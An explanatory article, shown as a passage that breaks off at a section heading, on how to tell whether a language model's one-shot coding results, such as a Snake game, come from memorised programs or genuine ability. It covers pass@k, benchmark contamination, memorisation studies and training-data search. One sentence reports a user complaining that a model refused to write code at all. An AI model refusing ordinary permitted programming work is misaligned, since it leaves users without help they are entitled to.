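# Memorised programs and one-shot coding scores: how to tell recall from ability

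## The snake game as a coding test, and what counts as memorisation

In a one-shot coding test, someone asks a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, for a complete program in a single request and judges the first result, with no feedback or second try. The program is usually a small, well-known game such as Snake, Tetris, Minesweeper or Space Invaders. The test is easy to run because the request takes one sentence and even a person who cannot program can see whether the game works. But models learn from the public web, which has thousands of versions of these games. A working game may therefore depend a good deal on recall of programs that other people wrote, and anyone judging the score needs some idea of how much.

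Hobbyists, journalists and AI companies all run tests of this sort. Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about language models, prompts new ones with "Write an HTML and JavaScript page implementing space invaders" and posts the results. In TechRadar's *I used Claude AI to build a Breakout clone in five minutes*, a journalist compared the result with an Asteroids game that had taken hours to build with Claude a year earlier. VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches GPT-5* describes an OpenAI demonstration in which one paragraph of instructions produced a web app for learning French that included a small game about a mouse collecting cheese. In *refused more than original*, a post on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, the user Insanelycool ranked a model among the worst for coding after little more than asking it for a snake game in several programming languages.

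### One prompt and the program it calls for

Snake is about the simplest of these games. CorvidLabs, which puts one-shot programs by many models on a public page, treats it as the warm-up before Tetris and Space Invaders. In May 2023 lgastako (2023) posted a one-sentence request for the game on the code-sharing site GitHub, together with the program that came back. A close relative of that request will serve as the standing example:

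> Write a classic Snake game in a single HTML file, with all CSS and JavaScript inline.

HTML, CSS and JavaScript are the languages of web pages, so the answer should be one file that opens in a browser and plays. A minimal version needs these parts:

- a grid, for instance the 20 by 20 squares of Hack Club's *Build a Snake game on canvas*, a beginners' tutorial
- a list of the cells that the snake's body covers, head first
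- a current direction, which the arrow keys change
- a piece of food in a random free cell
- a collision check
- a loop that moves the snake several times a second and redraws the picture

On each pass through the loop, the program adds the direction to the head's position to get the new head cell. If that cell is outside the grid or on the body, the game ends. Otherwise, the program adds the cell to the front of the list. If the cell holds food, the program places new food and keeps the tail, so the snake grows by one cell. If not, it drops the last cell. These steps make up nearly the whole program. The best-known trap is the fast double turn. If the snake is heading right and the player presses up and then left within a single step, the snake runs into its own neck unless the program guards against it.

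Whether the program runs is too weak a standard for success. CorvidLabs' *the one shot arcade* reports that one chess program got full marks from automated checks of its structure but crashed on the first input, and that models drew Breakout when asked for Space Invaders. For the standing prompt, a pass should mean that the page loads without errors, the arrow keys steer the snake, food lengthens it by one cell, and hitting a wall or its own body ends the game.

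A tester in late 2026 also has to watch for models offering a different game from the one requested. In November, Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban* reported that when a user asks for a copy of an existing game, Claude now offers an original game in the same genre. Anthropic had previously blocked such requests altogether. Such an offer is not a coding failure, and testers should record it separately.

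Writing a snake game is also a different ability from playing one. For its *SnakeBench* benchmark, ARC Prize, a foundation that builds AI benchmarks, had 50 models steer snakes against each other in about 2,800 matches, giving each model the board as text and asking for one move at a time. Most of those models, now long superseded, lost track of where their own snake was. Yet OpenAI's o1-pro wrote the game engine in what ARC Prize calls one shot, with minimal re-prompting. ARC Prize had asked for a turn-based game with any number of snakes, a grid of any size and a replay function, so a memorised copy of the standard game would not have met the request.

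### Training, scores and benchmarks

A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. Developers train it on a huge amount of text and code, split into tokens of a few characters each. During training, the model computes a probability for every possible next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the token that came next more probable. Further training rewards useful answers, including programs that pass tests. When a user sends a prompt, the software draws a next token according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats until the answer is complete. This process doesn't require looking up a file. Anything the model retains from a training text is stored in its parameters, which makes it hard to tell from outside whether the model has recalled a program or worked it out.

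A model's training cutoff is the date after which no new material entered its training data. A familiar task is one that had many public solutions before training, and the standing prompt is a very familiar task for any current model.

Since the drawing of tokens is partly random, the same prompt can yield a good program on one try and a broken one on the next. So a single try reveals little about the underlying chance of success. The usual measure is pass@1, the estimated probability that one attempt at a task passes all its tests. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the general formula for at least one success in *k* attempts. The tester generates *n* programs for a task, counts the number *c* that pass, and computes

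$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over the tasks. The fraction is the chance that *k* programs picked from the *n* are all failures. For *k* = 1 the expression shrinks to *c*/*n*: if 17 of 20 snake games pass, pass@1 is 0.85. The spread between tasks can be enormous. Chen and colleagues print three example problems on which their model's chance of success with one sample was 0.9, 0.17 and 0.005.

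A one-shot coding score is the share of tasks that a model solves in a single attempt, with no feedback or correction. (Machine-learning papers often use "one-shot" differently, for a prompt that contains one worked example.) A coding agent that runs its own program, reads the error messages and fixes the fault has had feedback, so its result is not one-shot even if the user typed only one sentence.

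A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of marking them. Three benchmarks come up constantly in the debate about recall.

HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 hand-written Python problems, each with the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, and an average of 7.7 tests. Their model Codex solved 28.8% of them in 2021 with one attempt at each, and *L2MAC* (2023) reported 90.2% for a system built on GPT-4.

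*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems), a set of 974 small Python tasks collected from crowdworkers. Each task has a short description and three tests, and the median solution is five lines long. The largest model tested could solve 59.6% of the problems after seeing a few examples in the prompt.

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) consists of 2,294 real bug reports and feature requests from 12 Python projects. For each one, the model must edit the project's code so that the relevant tests pass. The best model resolved 1.96% of these tasks in 2023, while *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper* reports a score of more than 80% for the coding agents of 2025.

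All of these benchmarks are open to contamination, the presence in training data of their tasks or solutions, or of close equivalents. Chen and colleagues wrote their problems by hand for this reason. They had trained Codex on code from 54 million GitHub repositories, and more than ten public repositories held solutions to problems from the programming-contest site Codeforces. The MBPP crowdworkers could consult the internet while writing problems, though Austin and colleagues found only a small overlap between the solutions and their training data. In SWE-bench, the human fixes were public from the start. Jimenez and colleagues compared issues from before and after 2023 and found little difference for most models. Claude 2, when given the files that needed editing, resolved 4.87% of the earlier issues and 4.23% of the later ones. This is mildly reassuring, but at such low scores, noise could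 mask a sizeable effect of recall.

Informal tests become less reliable over time in the same way. Once someone publishes a prompt with a gallery of answers, the next model can be trained on both.

### Four ways to arrive at a working game

If a model answers the standing prompt with a snake game that passes every check, it may have recalled a program verbatim, recalled one nearly verbatim, filled in a remembered template, or constructed the program from the rules of the game.

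Verbatim recall means reproducing a training text token for token. Researchers test for it, as *FictionalQA* (2025) explains, by giving a model the beginning of a training text and checking whether it produces the rest exactly. *Recite, Reconstruct, Recollect* (Prashanth, Deng and colleagues, 2024) counted a text as memorised if a prompt of 32 tokens produced the next 32 exactly. That is only a few lines of code, whereas a snake game runs to many hundreds of tokens. The paper also found that when models recited code that had appeared many times in training, it was mostly web page boilerplate. The program that lgastako received and Hack Club's tutorial both begin with the same document declaration and character-set line, but so do countless unrelated pages. An exact match on those lines is therefore no evidence that a model copied a particular snake game, but a match across the movement and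 collision code, including odd variable names and comments, would be hard to explain except by copying.

Near-verbatim memorisation means reproducing a training text with only small differences, such as new colours or renamed variables. It has no natural boundary, so anyone reporting it must state a similarity threshold. One method in the survey *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (2025) is to count the edits that turn one text into the other, divide by length, and set a cut-off. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) instead uses BLEU, a score for overlapping word sequences, with a threshold of 0.75. Neither measure is a good guide to whether a program works. A snake game nearly identical to a published one can fail because of a single wrong sign, and when Chen and colleagues plotted BLEU scores for correct and incorrect solutions, the two distributions overlapped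 heavily.

A model that has memorised a template can use it to write new text. Prashanth and colleagues use the word "reconstruct" for filling in the gaps in a learned pattern, which can let a model produce a text perfectly without having seen it in training. The templates they could detect automatically were repeated tokens and counting sequences, which are much simpler than a snake template would be. A snake template would have the six parts in their usual order, with blanks for grid size, speed and colours. Templates are easiest to notice when a model uses the wrong one. In August 2025 the programming site Invent with Python (2025) found that the leading chatbots produced Pong when asked for pinball, and drew perfect circles where a lava lamp should have had shapeless blobs. Current models are much better at unusual requests, but the disappearance of such obvious errors does not mean that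 models have stopped relying on templates.

A model can also show functional memorisation, which means reproducing the behaviour of a training program in code whose text differs from it. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* tests for this by running the programs, and finds cases that comparing their text misses. The rules of Snake fix the game's behaviour almost completely, so two programmers who have never seen each other's work will write games that behave alike. Matching behaviour therefore does not by itself prove memorisation. The paper compares each model with a reference model to allow for code that is predictable anyway.

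Construction means writing a program from a statement of the rules it must follow. The good evidence for it comes from games that did not already exist. Salge (2026), in *Escape from Earth*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a three-page game concept from 2005 that nobody had implemented, and 17 minutes later had a playable game with all the features in the document, though it was rather too easy. Willison (2026), in *The October inflection point for vibe game development*, used a single prompt to get a game about spotting differences between two computer-generated trees. van Gilst (2026), in *Shepherd's Dog*, had a private game idea that earlier models failed to build, but Claude Fable 5 built it in one attempt, in 2,319 lines. This last case is slightly weaker evidence because van Gilst keeps the earlier models' attempts in a public repository. Still, recall of a finished program does not plausibly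 explain all three cases.

A model can construct a program and still rely on memory. Even a new game needs a loop, a keyboard handler and a collision check, and the training data contains thousands of each. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) cites research suggesting that memorisation may even be a precondition for generalising well. A model that can construct programs differs from one that only recalls them in what it can do when no stored plan fits the request, and the standing prompt never tests that. Comparing the output with published code can expose copying, but it cannot show whether the model filled in a template well or built the program from the rules, because for classic Snake both may produce the same program.

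### "It can write this program" and "it can program"

How much memorisation matters depends on what someone claims the score shows. The modest claim is that the model can write this program. The broader claim is that the model can program, meaning that it would also succeed at tasks nobody has tried on it. Arguments about one-shot games tend to confuse the two. When commenters on the forum Hacker News attacked the Space Invaders test, Willison, posting as simonw, defended it as a quick way to find out whether a model can produce working JavaScript for a moderately complex challenge. A critic answered that it proved nothing about the model's "fundamental capability". They can both be right, because Willison was defending the modest claim and the critic was disputing the broader one.

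Memorisation does little harm to the modest claim that a model can produce a snake game on request. The user gets a working game whether the code was recalled or reasoned out, though copied code may raise licensing issues, and a pass@1 of 0.85 on a fixed prompt fairly predicts the next attempt at that prompt. The larger claim, that the model can also do other coding tasks, holds only if it solved the first task by means that it can use on the rest. Recalling a published snake game doesn't help it write a payroll system that has never been public, while a memorised template helps to the extent that the new task resembles the old one.

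A model that cannot produce a working snake game, despite the many solutions in its training data, is unlikely to do better on tasks with no solutions there. Insanelycool's harsh verdict, posted on Hugging Face, was therefore better supported than a favourable one from the same test would have been. However, part of the complaint was that the model refused to write code at all, and a refusal is weak evidence of what it could have written.

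## Why language models reproduce common programs

Language models retain common programs, such as snake games, as a by-product of learning to predict the next token. The same training that teaches a model the grammar of JavaScript can also store a whole file in its parameters if the file appears often enough in the training data.

### How repetition becomes near-certainty

Each adjustment of the parameters during training reduces a penalty of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. The penalty is zero when $p$ is 1 and grows without limit as $p$ nears 0. One passage causes one small adjustment, so if a thousand files contain the same passage, the model gets roughly a thousand adjustments in the same direction, and the probability of each next token climbs towards 1.

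Training files that start the same way can continue differently. The average penalty is then lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. If 60% of snake games use a grid size of 20, the model does best by giving 20 a probability of 0.6 at that point.

The probability of writing one exact program is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it:

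$$P(\text{program}) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

A 300-token program is short for a snake game. If every token has a probability of 0.9, the exact text has a probability of $0.9^{300}$, or about 2 in 100 trillion. At 0.99 per token it appears in about 5% of samples, and at 0.999 in about 74%. Length matters just as much. A 900-token program appears exactly in about 41% of samples at 0.999 per token, but in only about one in 8,500 at 0.99. *A Multi-Perspective Analysis of Memorization in Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that the number of memorised passages fell as the required continuation got longer.

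Real programs mix near-certain tokens with open choices. Suppose that 290 of a program's 300 tokens each have a probability of 0.999, and the other ten are each a choice between two equally likely names or colours. The model has a 75% chance of reproducing all 290 near-certain tokens, but the ten open choices reduce its chance of reproducing the exact program to about 0.07%.

### Greedy decoding and temperature

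The tester's settings can change these figures enormously. Before the software draws a token, the model has computed a score $z_i$ for each candidate. The software converts the scores to probabilities with a formula that contains an adjustable number, the temperature $\tau$:

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{z_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/\tau}}$$

A temperature of 1 leaves the model's own probabilities alone. Lower values favour the likeliest tokens, and higher values give the others more of a chance. If each token has only one serious rival, the effect is easy to work out: at temperature 0.5 the odds are squared, so 9 to 1 becomes 81 to 1, and at temperature 2 they shrink to their square root, 3 to 1. For the 300-token program, that gives:

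| Probability of each token at temperature 1 | Exact text at temperature 0.5 | At temperature 1 | At temperature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 2.5% | 2 in 100 trillion | practically never |
| 0.99 | 97% | 5% | 3 in 10 trillion |
| 0.999 | over 99.9% | 74% | 1 in 11,000 |

In greedy decoding, which is the limit as the temperature approaches 0, the software always takes the most probable token, so only the ranking of tokens matters. If each token of a long program has a probability of 0.9, greedy decoding reproduces the program word for word every time, while random sampling would almost never produce it. The same model can therefore appear to copy programs at one temperature and write original ones at another, so a tester who compares two models needs to know that both ran at the same temperature.

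High temperatures suppress memorised code logic more than other memorised text, such as licence notices. In *Unveiling Memorization in Code Models*, Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) collected memorised snippets from a Python model and sorted 381 of them by content. With ordinary sampling, 239 contained code logic. When the temperature started at 20 and fell to 1 over the first 20 tokens, only 100 did, and licence notices made up most of the rest. The paper's explanation is that program logic is harder to memorise, so a little added randomness is enough to stop the model reproducing it.

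### Copies, model size and prompt length

The classic measurements come from *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022). The paper used greedy decoding to test whether the GPT-Neo models could reproduce verbatim 50-token stretches of the Pile, the 825-gigabyte public collection of text and code they were trained on.

A model ten times larger reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. Passages that occurred only a few times were rarely reproduced, while the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of those with 100 copies. Longer prompts also increased the share that the 6-billion-parameter model completed, from 33% with 50 tokens of prompt to 65% with 450.

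These percentages come from a sample that Carlini and colleagues deliberately filled with repeated passages. From a random sample, they estimated that the largest model had memorised at least 1% of the Pile. As a control, they tested the repeated passages on GPT-2, which was trained on other web pages. It completed about 6% of them, while a GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%. The passages GPT-2 completed were mostly number sequences and stock phrases that any decent model could continue, and the remaining gap is hard to explain except by memorisation.

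These numbers may not apply to current models. The models tested are tiny by 2026 standards, and even at the time the effect varied a great deal with the training data. A 66-billion-parameter model from another family, trained on a deduplicated data set that overlapped with the Pile, memorised a smaller fraction of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo did.

The standing prompt for the snake game contains no code, so it gives the model much less context than a long extract from somebody's file would. Carlini and colleagues mention a report that GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, seldom produced memorised code unless the prompt already held a long excerpt of similar code. Extraction experiments therefore probably overstate how much exact text a one-sentence request will produce. However, the model's output becomes part of its context as it writes. Once its first 50 tokens match a popular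 tutorial, the model is in much the same position as if it had received those tokens as a prompt, and it becomes more likely to continue with the tutorial.

### How much a model can hold

Later work measured a limit on how much a model can memorise. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small GPT-style models on random strings, which have no pattern to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The stored information grew with the data set and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. This figure depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits from earlier work, and *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured only about 0.8 bits in a task with random labels. However, capacity rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters in both the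 random-string and random-label experiments.

At 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters can hold about 29 billion bits. Morris and colleagues mention a model of that size trained on 15 trillion tokens, which leaves about 0.002 bits per token. Such a model cannot keep its training data word for word.

A language model can easily memorise one famous program. If its general knowledge of code already gives each token of a 300-token program a probability of 0.9, storing the exact text takes only about 46 more bits, since $0.9^{300}$ is about $2^{-46}$, and 13 parameters can hold that much. A model's total capacity limits how many texts it can memorise, but has little bearing on whether it has memorised a particular common one.

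Morris and colleagues carefully removed duplicates from real text, then tested extraction on both training passages and passages the models had never seen. With enough training data, the two success rates became almost identical, so all the apparent extraction of training text was by then ordinary prediction of predictable text. An exact match alone therefore does not show that a model memorised a passage. The snake game could still be memorised, however, because it has thousands of published versions, and the experiments excluded that kind of repeated material.

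### Duplicate code, and what code models memorised

Public code contains many duplicate files. *DéjàVu* (Lopes et al., 2017) examined 4.5 million GitHub projects, excluding forks, which are copies that GitHub creates and labels. The projects contained more than 400 million files in four languages, but only 85 million were distinct. Exact copies made up 94% of JavaScript files, 73% of C++ files, 71% of Python files and 40% of Java files.

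Much of the JavaScript figure comes from developers storing whole third-party libraries alongside their own code. The 6% of projects that included the standard folder for these libraries accounted for almost 70% of all the files. So the study does not show that people copy small games at anything like that rate. It is relevant to Snake indirectly, because an unfiltered training set drawn from GitHub will contain a great many copies, including copies of common web code.

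Developers usually filter duplicates out of training data, but near-copies can remain. The makers of CodeParrot, the Python model that Yang and colleagues studied, removed exact duplicates by comparing fingerprints of the files, computed with spaces removed. Renaming a single variable changes a file's fingerprint, so two snake games that differ only in the colour of the food would both stay in the training data. About 57% of 20,000 outputs from the model still contained at least six consecutive lines found verbatim in its training data. Snippets that appeared more often in the training data also tended to appear more often in the output, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

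The 57% is less alarming than it sounds because much of the memorised material was boilerplate. Of the 381 snippets from ordinary sampling, 216 contained licence or copyright text and 129 contained import statements, the lines that load other code. Only 39 included a method definition. More of the memorised snippets contained program logic when the prompt was the first line of a function, which is closer to how programmers use these models.

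CodeParrot also shows how little memorisation can help. A smaller model with the same design and training data had memorised snippets in only 43% of its outputs, yet the two scored almost the same on HumanEval, with a pass@1 of 3.8% for the large one and 3.6% for the small one. Both scores are very low, so retaining a lot of public code had evidently not taught either model to solve new problems.

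Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023), in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code*, report that a 16-billion-parameter code model reproduced 47% of their test samples. The figure can't be applied to code in general, because every sample came from a Python file with at least five duplicates on GitHub, and another model had already completed each one from a longer prompt. Within this set, larger models again memorised more. Models reproduced data tables such as dictionaries more often than ordinary code, so a model might reproduce a snake game's table linking arrow keys to directions more accurately than its collision check. Al-Kaswan and colleagues had expected code models to memorise more than models of ordinary prose, because code is so regular, but found that they memorised less.

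### Reciting, reconstructing and recollecting

Prashanth and colleagues sort memorised passages by why the model could reproduce them. A model recites a passage that occurs many times in the training data, with the paper setting the threshold at six duplicates. It reconstructs a passage that follows a predictable pattern. It recollects the remaining passages, which are both rare and hard to predict.

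Recitation made up most of the memorised material in models of every size. Recollection grew fastest, from 4.5% of the memorised passages in a 70-million-parameter model to 11.3% in a 12-billion-parameter model. Larger models thus seem to memorise more rare text, although much of the code that the paper's automatic rules classed as recollection followed templates the rules could not recognise.

The categories apply to passages of 64 tokens, so a single snake game can contain all three. The web page boilerplate at the top is recitation. A joke in a comment or an odd name for the food is recollection if it comes from one obscure repository. The movement and collision code is harder to classify. Some versions have probably been copied often enough to count as recitation, but a model that has seen the same few steps in many slightly different forms can also reconstruct them from the pattern.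 Reconstruction seems more likely for most of the program.

### Why variation favours a template

Suppose one model trains on a thousand identical copies of a snake game, and another trains on a thousand versions whose authors each changed some names, colours and sizes. The first model gets a thousand updates towards the same text, so the probability it gives each token approaches 1. In the second model, only the tokens that all the versions share approach a probability of 1. Where the versions differ, the probability of each option approaches its frequency in the data. The second model therefore learns a template with blanks and how often each option fills each blank.

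When the model samples from such a template, it may produce a combination that nobody has published. If the template has ten independent blanks, and the most likely option for each has a probability of 0.6, only 0.6% of samples will contain the most likely option in every blank. Greedy decoding always produces that combination, but even this most typical snake game may not match any file in the training data.

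Limited capacity also favours learning the structure that variants of a program share. Storing a thousand variants as one structure with a few common options takes much less room than storing them as a thousand separate texts. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model starts to generalise when it runs out of room for individual items and has to share information between them. Removing duplicates from the training data also favours learning shared structure, because the usual filters delete identical copies and leave the variants.

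However, the blanks are not really independent. An author who calls the snake's body `trail` has probably borrowed other things from the same tutorial, and a model that starts with that name may reproduce the rest of it. Some versions of Snake were written independently and others were widely copied, so a model's output may follow the general template in one function and a particular person's code in the next.

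### Similar programs without copying

A program can also match an existing one without being recalled, because short programs with conventional names and few sensible designs can come out alike whoever writes them. In a Snake game, most programmers would call the snake `snake` and the food `food`, and keep the body in a list. Such coincidences occur in human code too. When Lopes and colleagues examined a small sample of near-identical files, they identified accidental clones as one kind.

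Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) point out in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* that a model can write out the numbers from 1 to 1,000 without having memorised the list. They also imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both memorise a German paragraph and recite it perfectly. The German speaker relies less on memory because they could have guessed much of the paragraph. Similarly, a model with a good command of JavaScript could guess much of the code for Snake, so it relies less on memory when it writes the game.

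A program can match a published one by coincidence. Suppose that a snake game involves ten free choices, each between two equally popular options, and that everything else is fixed. There are then 1,024 possible programs. If a thousand people have each published one, a newly written game has about a 62% chance of exactly matching at least one of them without any copying. With 30 such choices, the chance falls to about one in a million. These figures are artificial, but they show that copying should be judged by how many free choices agree, because the length of a match is a poor guide.

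### The counterfactual test

Whether a model has memorised a program or could have predicted it anyway is a question about what would have happened without the program in training. A counterfactual test answers it by comparing a model trained on an item with a similar model that was not. Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, define the memorisation of an item $x$ as

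$$\text{mem}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{S \ni x}\big[M(A(S), x)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{S' \not\ni x}\big[M(A(S'), x)\big]$$

Here $S$ is a training set that includes the item, $S'$ is one that leaves it out, $A(S)$ is the model that results from training on $S$, and $M$ measures how well the model does on the item. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many training sets and training runs. A large difference means the model needed to see this item to do well on it. If the difference is near zero, the model either learned to predict the item from other data, in which case both averages are high, or never learned it, in which case both are low. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026), for instance, still uses this definition.

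To estimate how much seeing a document helps a model predict its text, Zhang and colleagues trained 400 small models, each on a random quarter of about two million documents. For any given document, roughly 100 models had seen it and 300 had not. The document's score was the difference between the two groups in the average share of next tokens they predicted correctly. A news story about a student's suspension from school scored 0.28. Two investor notices from the same template scored about 0.04, because models that had not seen one notice had seen many others like it.

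Among documents with near-duplicates, the score fell as the number of near-duplicates rose, with a correlation of −0.39. The same would happen with a snake game. If an experimenter withholds one snake game and leaves thousands in place, the model will write Snake as well as before, and the test will wrongly suggest that memory plays no part. The experimenter has to withhold the whole family to learn how much the model depends on published snake games, including semantic duplicates, which solve the same problem in different words or code. If a model trained without any of them still writes much the same program, convention and general skill explain the resemblance. If its game comes out very differently or fails to run, the model depended on the published games. The experimenter can use pass@1 as the measure $M$ to find out how much those games add to a score.

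Different measures of memorisation can rank the same strings in opposite orders. Ghosh and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on strings from an artificial grammar and tracked three that differed in frequency. When they measured memorisation by how well the model could reproduce each string, it memorised the most frequent one first. The order was reversed under the counterfactual measure, and under a stricter one that compares the model with the best its counterpart ever achieves without the string, because a frequent string shares more of its rules with the rest of the data. A very common program can therefore be the easiest to reproduce even though any single copy contributes the least to the model's ability to reproduce it.

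The test's main drawback is that it requires training many models, because two training runs on the same data already differ by chance. Zhang and colleagues found that their rankings of documents became stable at around 96 models or more, and those models had only about 112 million parameters and were trained on English prose. Carlini and colleagues rejected the method as impractical for large models, and outside evaluators of a commercial model can't run it at all.

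An outsider can still approximate this comparison by substituting another model for the missing one. GPT-2 was the substitute in the 2022 experiments, and the study of functional memorisation uses a reference model in a similar way. A substitute always differs from the model under test in more than its exposure to the one program. For example, a model that predates a program's publication cannot have memorised it, but it may fail to write the program because it is worse at programming.

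## Finding out how familiar a task is

The first check uses only the training data. If nobody had published a program like the requested one before the training cutoff, the model can't have recalled it, and there is little for the later checks to find. An evaluator can settle this more precisely if the developer has released the training data, but most developers have not.

### Three ways a task leaks

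*On Leakage of Code Generation Evaluation Datasets* (Matton, Sherborne and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways a benchmark can influence a model: direct copies in the training data, synthetic training data, and selecting models by their benchmark scores.

Direct copies are the most obvious way for benchmark questions to get into training data. Matton and colleagues searched GitHub for the text of the HumanEval prompts and found every one at least 43 times, with a median of 99. Developers collect code from GitHub in bulk, so these copies can reach a model without anyone cheating. A company that trains on samples of its customers' requests will also pick up benchmark questions that testers have sent, and presumably many requests for snake games.

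Synthetic training data are problems and solutions that an existing model has written for training a new one. A popular set called evol-instruct has 110,000 of them, many equivalent to HumanEval problems. Matton and colleagues added this set to the fine-tuning of a Cohere model (fine-tuning is further training on a smaller data set). The model's HumanEval score rose by 9% and its MBPP score by 2%, but its score on LBPP, a benchmark they had just written, did not change. HumanEval may have leaked into evol-instruct, or 110,000 short exercises may cover most of the short exercises anyone would think of. Matton and colleagues leave open which explanation is right, and either would have the same effect on the score.

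Model selection can leak a benchmark even when none of its tasks are in the training data. A developer who saves ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best HumanEval score has partly selected for luck. Suppose all ten have an 80% chance of solving each of the 164 problems, and their results vary independently. The standard deviation of a score is then about 3 percentage points, and the best of the ten will score about 85% on average. That version would average 80% on a new benchmark of equal difficulty. Real versions of one model tend to fail the same problems, so the effect is usually smaller.

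Searching the training data can't detect this third route, selection, and the evidence for it is thinner. Among the 28 models that Matton and colleagues tested, Mistral Large came first on HumanEval but fifth on LBPP, which could reflect selection, direct leakage or an ordinary difference in skills. The general drop in scores, up to 43% for the leading HumanEval models, is even weaker evidence, because the people who wrote LBPP had instructions to write problems that a strong model couldn't solve.

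### Searching open training data

Where the training data are open, it makes sense to search first for exact text, then by meaning, and then to have a judge read the results.

*Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) describes a search engine that counts how often a sequence of tokens of any length occurs in a corpus. It uses a suffix array, a list of every position in the corpus, sorted by the text that starts there. All occurrences of a phrase are neighbours in this list, so the engine can count them by finding the first and last. On RedPajama, an open collection of 1.4 trillion tokens, a count takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. When the paper came out, the public web interface also covered the Pile and two other open collections, Dolma and C4. For the snake prompt, the engine's most useful function is fetching documents that contain several given phrases at once. A count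 of `snake.unshift(head)`, the usual JavaScript for adding a new head to the front of the list, mostly shows how common that idiom is, but a document that also contains a food variable and a game-over message is probably a snake game.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index but starts from an answer written by one of the OLMo models, whose training data the Allen Institute for AI publishes. It highlights passages of the answer that appear word for word in the training data and shows their source documents. For the largest OLMo 2 model, it searches 4.6 trillion tokens and takes about 4.5 seconds per answer. It suits prose better than code. A match can't run past a full stop or a line break, so a copied ten-line function never appears as one match. The tool also keeps only the longer and more unusual matches, about one for every 20 tokens of the answer.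 If many lines of a snake game are highlighted, the user still has to open the documents to find out whether the lines come from one published game or many unrelated files.

Exact search fails when someone renames the variables. To handle this, Gurioli, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets*, use a neural network to retrieve the 100 snippets it rates most similar, then rank them with Winnowing, a plagiarism-detection method that compares short hashed pieces of code. They tested this on fragments with some names replaced by random strings, searching among 100,000 snippets. The combination did about as well as Winnowing alone on 30-token fragments and up to 5.4% better on those of 60 tokens or more. It is also much faster on a large corpus, because Winnowing alone has to search all of it.

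A search by meaning goes further and can find the same problem in another programming language. An embedding model converts each text into a vector, a list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar content get similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness between a task $a$ and a training item $b$ is the cosine similarity:

$$\cos(a,b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

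The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The evaluator keeps the closest items for each task, perhaps 100. Many will be useless, because texts on the same topic have similar vectors even when they pose different problems.

So a person or a language model has to read each candidate and decide whether it solves the same problem. This judge needs careful instructions. For the standing prompt, a snake game with obstacles should count, since anyone who can write it can leave the obstacles out. A version in which the snake leaves through one wall and comes back through the opposite one is a near miss, because a pass requires the game to end when the snake hits the wall. An article on the history of Snake shouldn't count, however close its vector is. If the judge is a model, somebody should label a sample by hand to measure how often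 the model is wrong.

### Matches for MBPP and HumanEval

Riddell, Ni and Cohan, in *Quantifying Contamination in Evaluating Code Generation Capabilities of Language Models* (2024), searched the Pile and the Stack, a public collection of openly licensed code, for the reference solutions to MBPP and HumanEval. They slid a window the length of each solution through the code one character at a time and scored every position by edit distance. They then ran the 500 closest programs through Dolos, a plagiarism detector for student code that ignores variable names. They estimated that an exhaustive search of the Stack's Python files for MBPP alone would take 520,000 processor hours.

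Even this partial search found perfect matches in the Pile for 3.6% of the MBPP solutions and 12.2% of the HumanEval ones. In the Stack, it found them for 20.8% and 18.9%, although the Stack's makers had already removed text that matched either benchmark. Dolos does make mistakes, however. It scored a program that counts the numbers at or below zero as a perfect match for one that counts the numbers at or above zero.

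StarCoderBase, a 15.5-billion-parameter model trained on the Stack, solved 72% of the tenth of MBPP tasks with the closest matches in its training data and 22% of the tenth with the most distant. This gap alone proves little, because tasks with many published solutions may be easier. Riddell and colleagues got better evidence by comparing StarCoderBase with CodeGen-NL, a model of similar size trained on the Pile. Of the 104 MBPP tasks with a perfect match in the Stack, only two also had one in the Pile. StarCoderBase solved 71.2% of the 104 and 33.8% of the rest, while CodeGen-NL solved only 11.5% of the 104, against 19.6% of the whole benchmark. The 104 tasks were evidently not easy for a model that hadn't seen their solutions, so exposure probably explains much of StarCoderBase's advantage. The comparison doesn't work for HumanEval, because most of the tasks with a match in the Pile also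 had one in the Stack.

### Semantic duplicates in the Olmo 3 data

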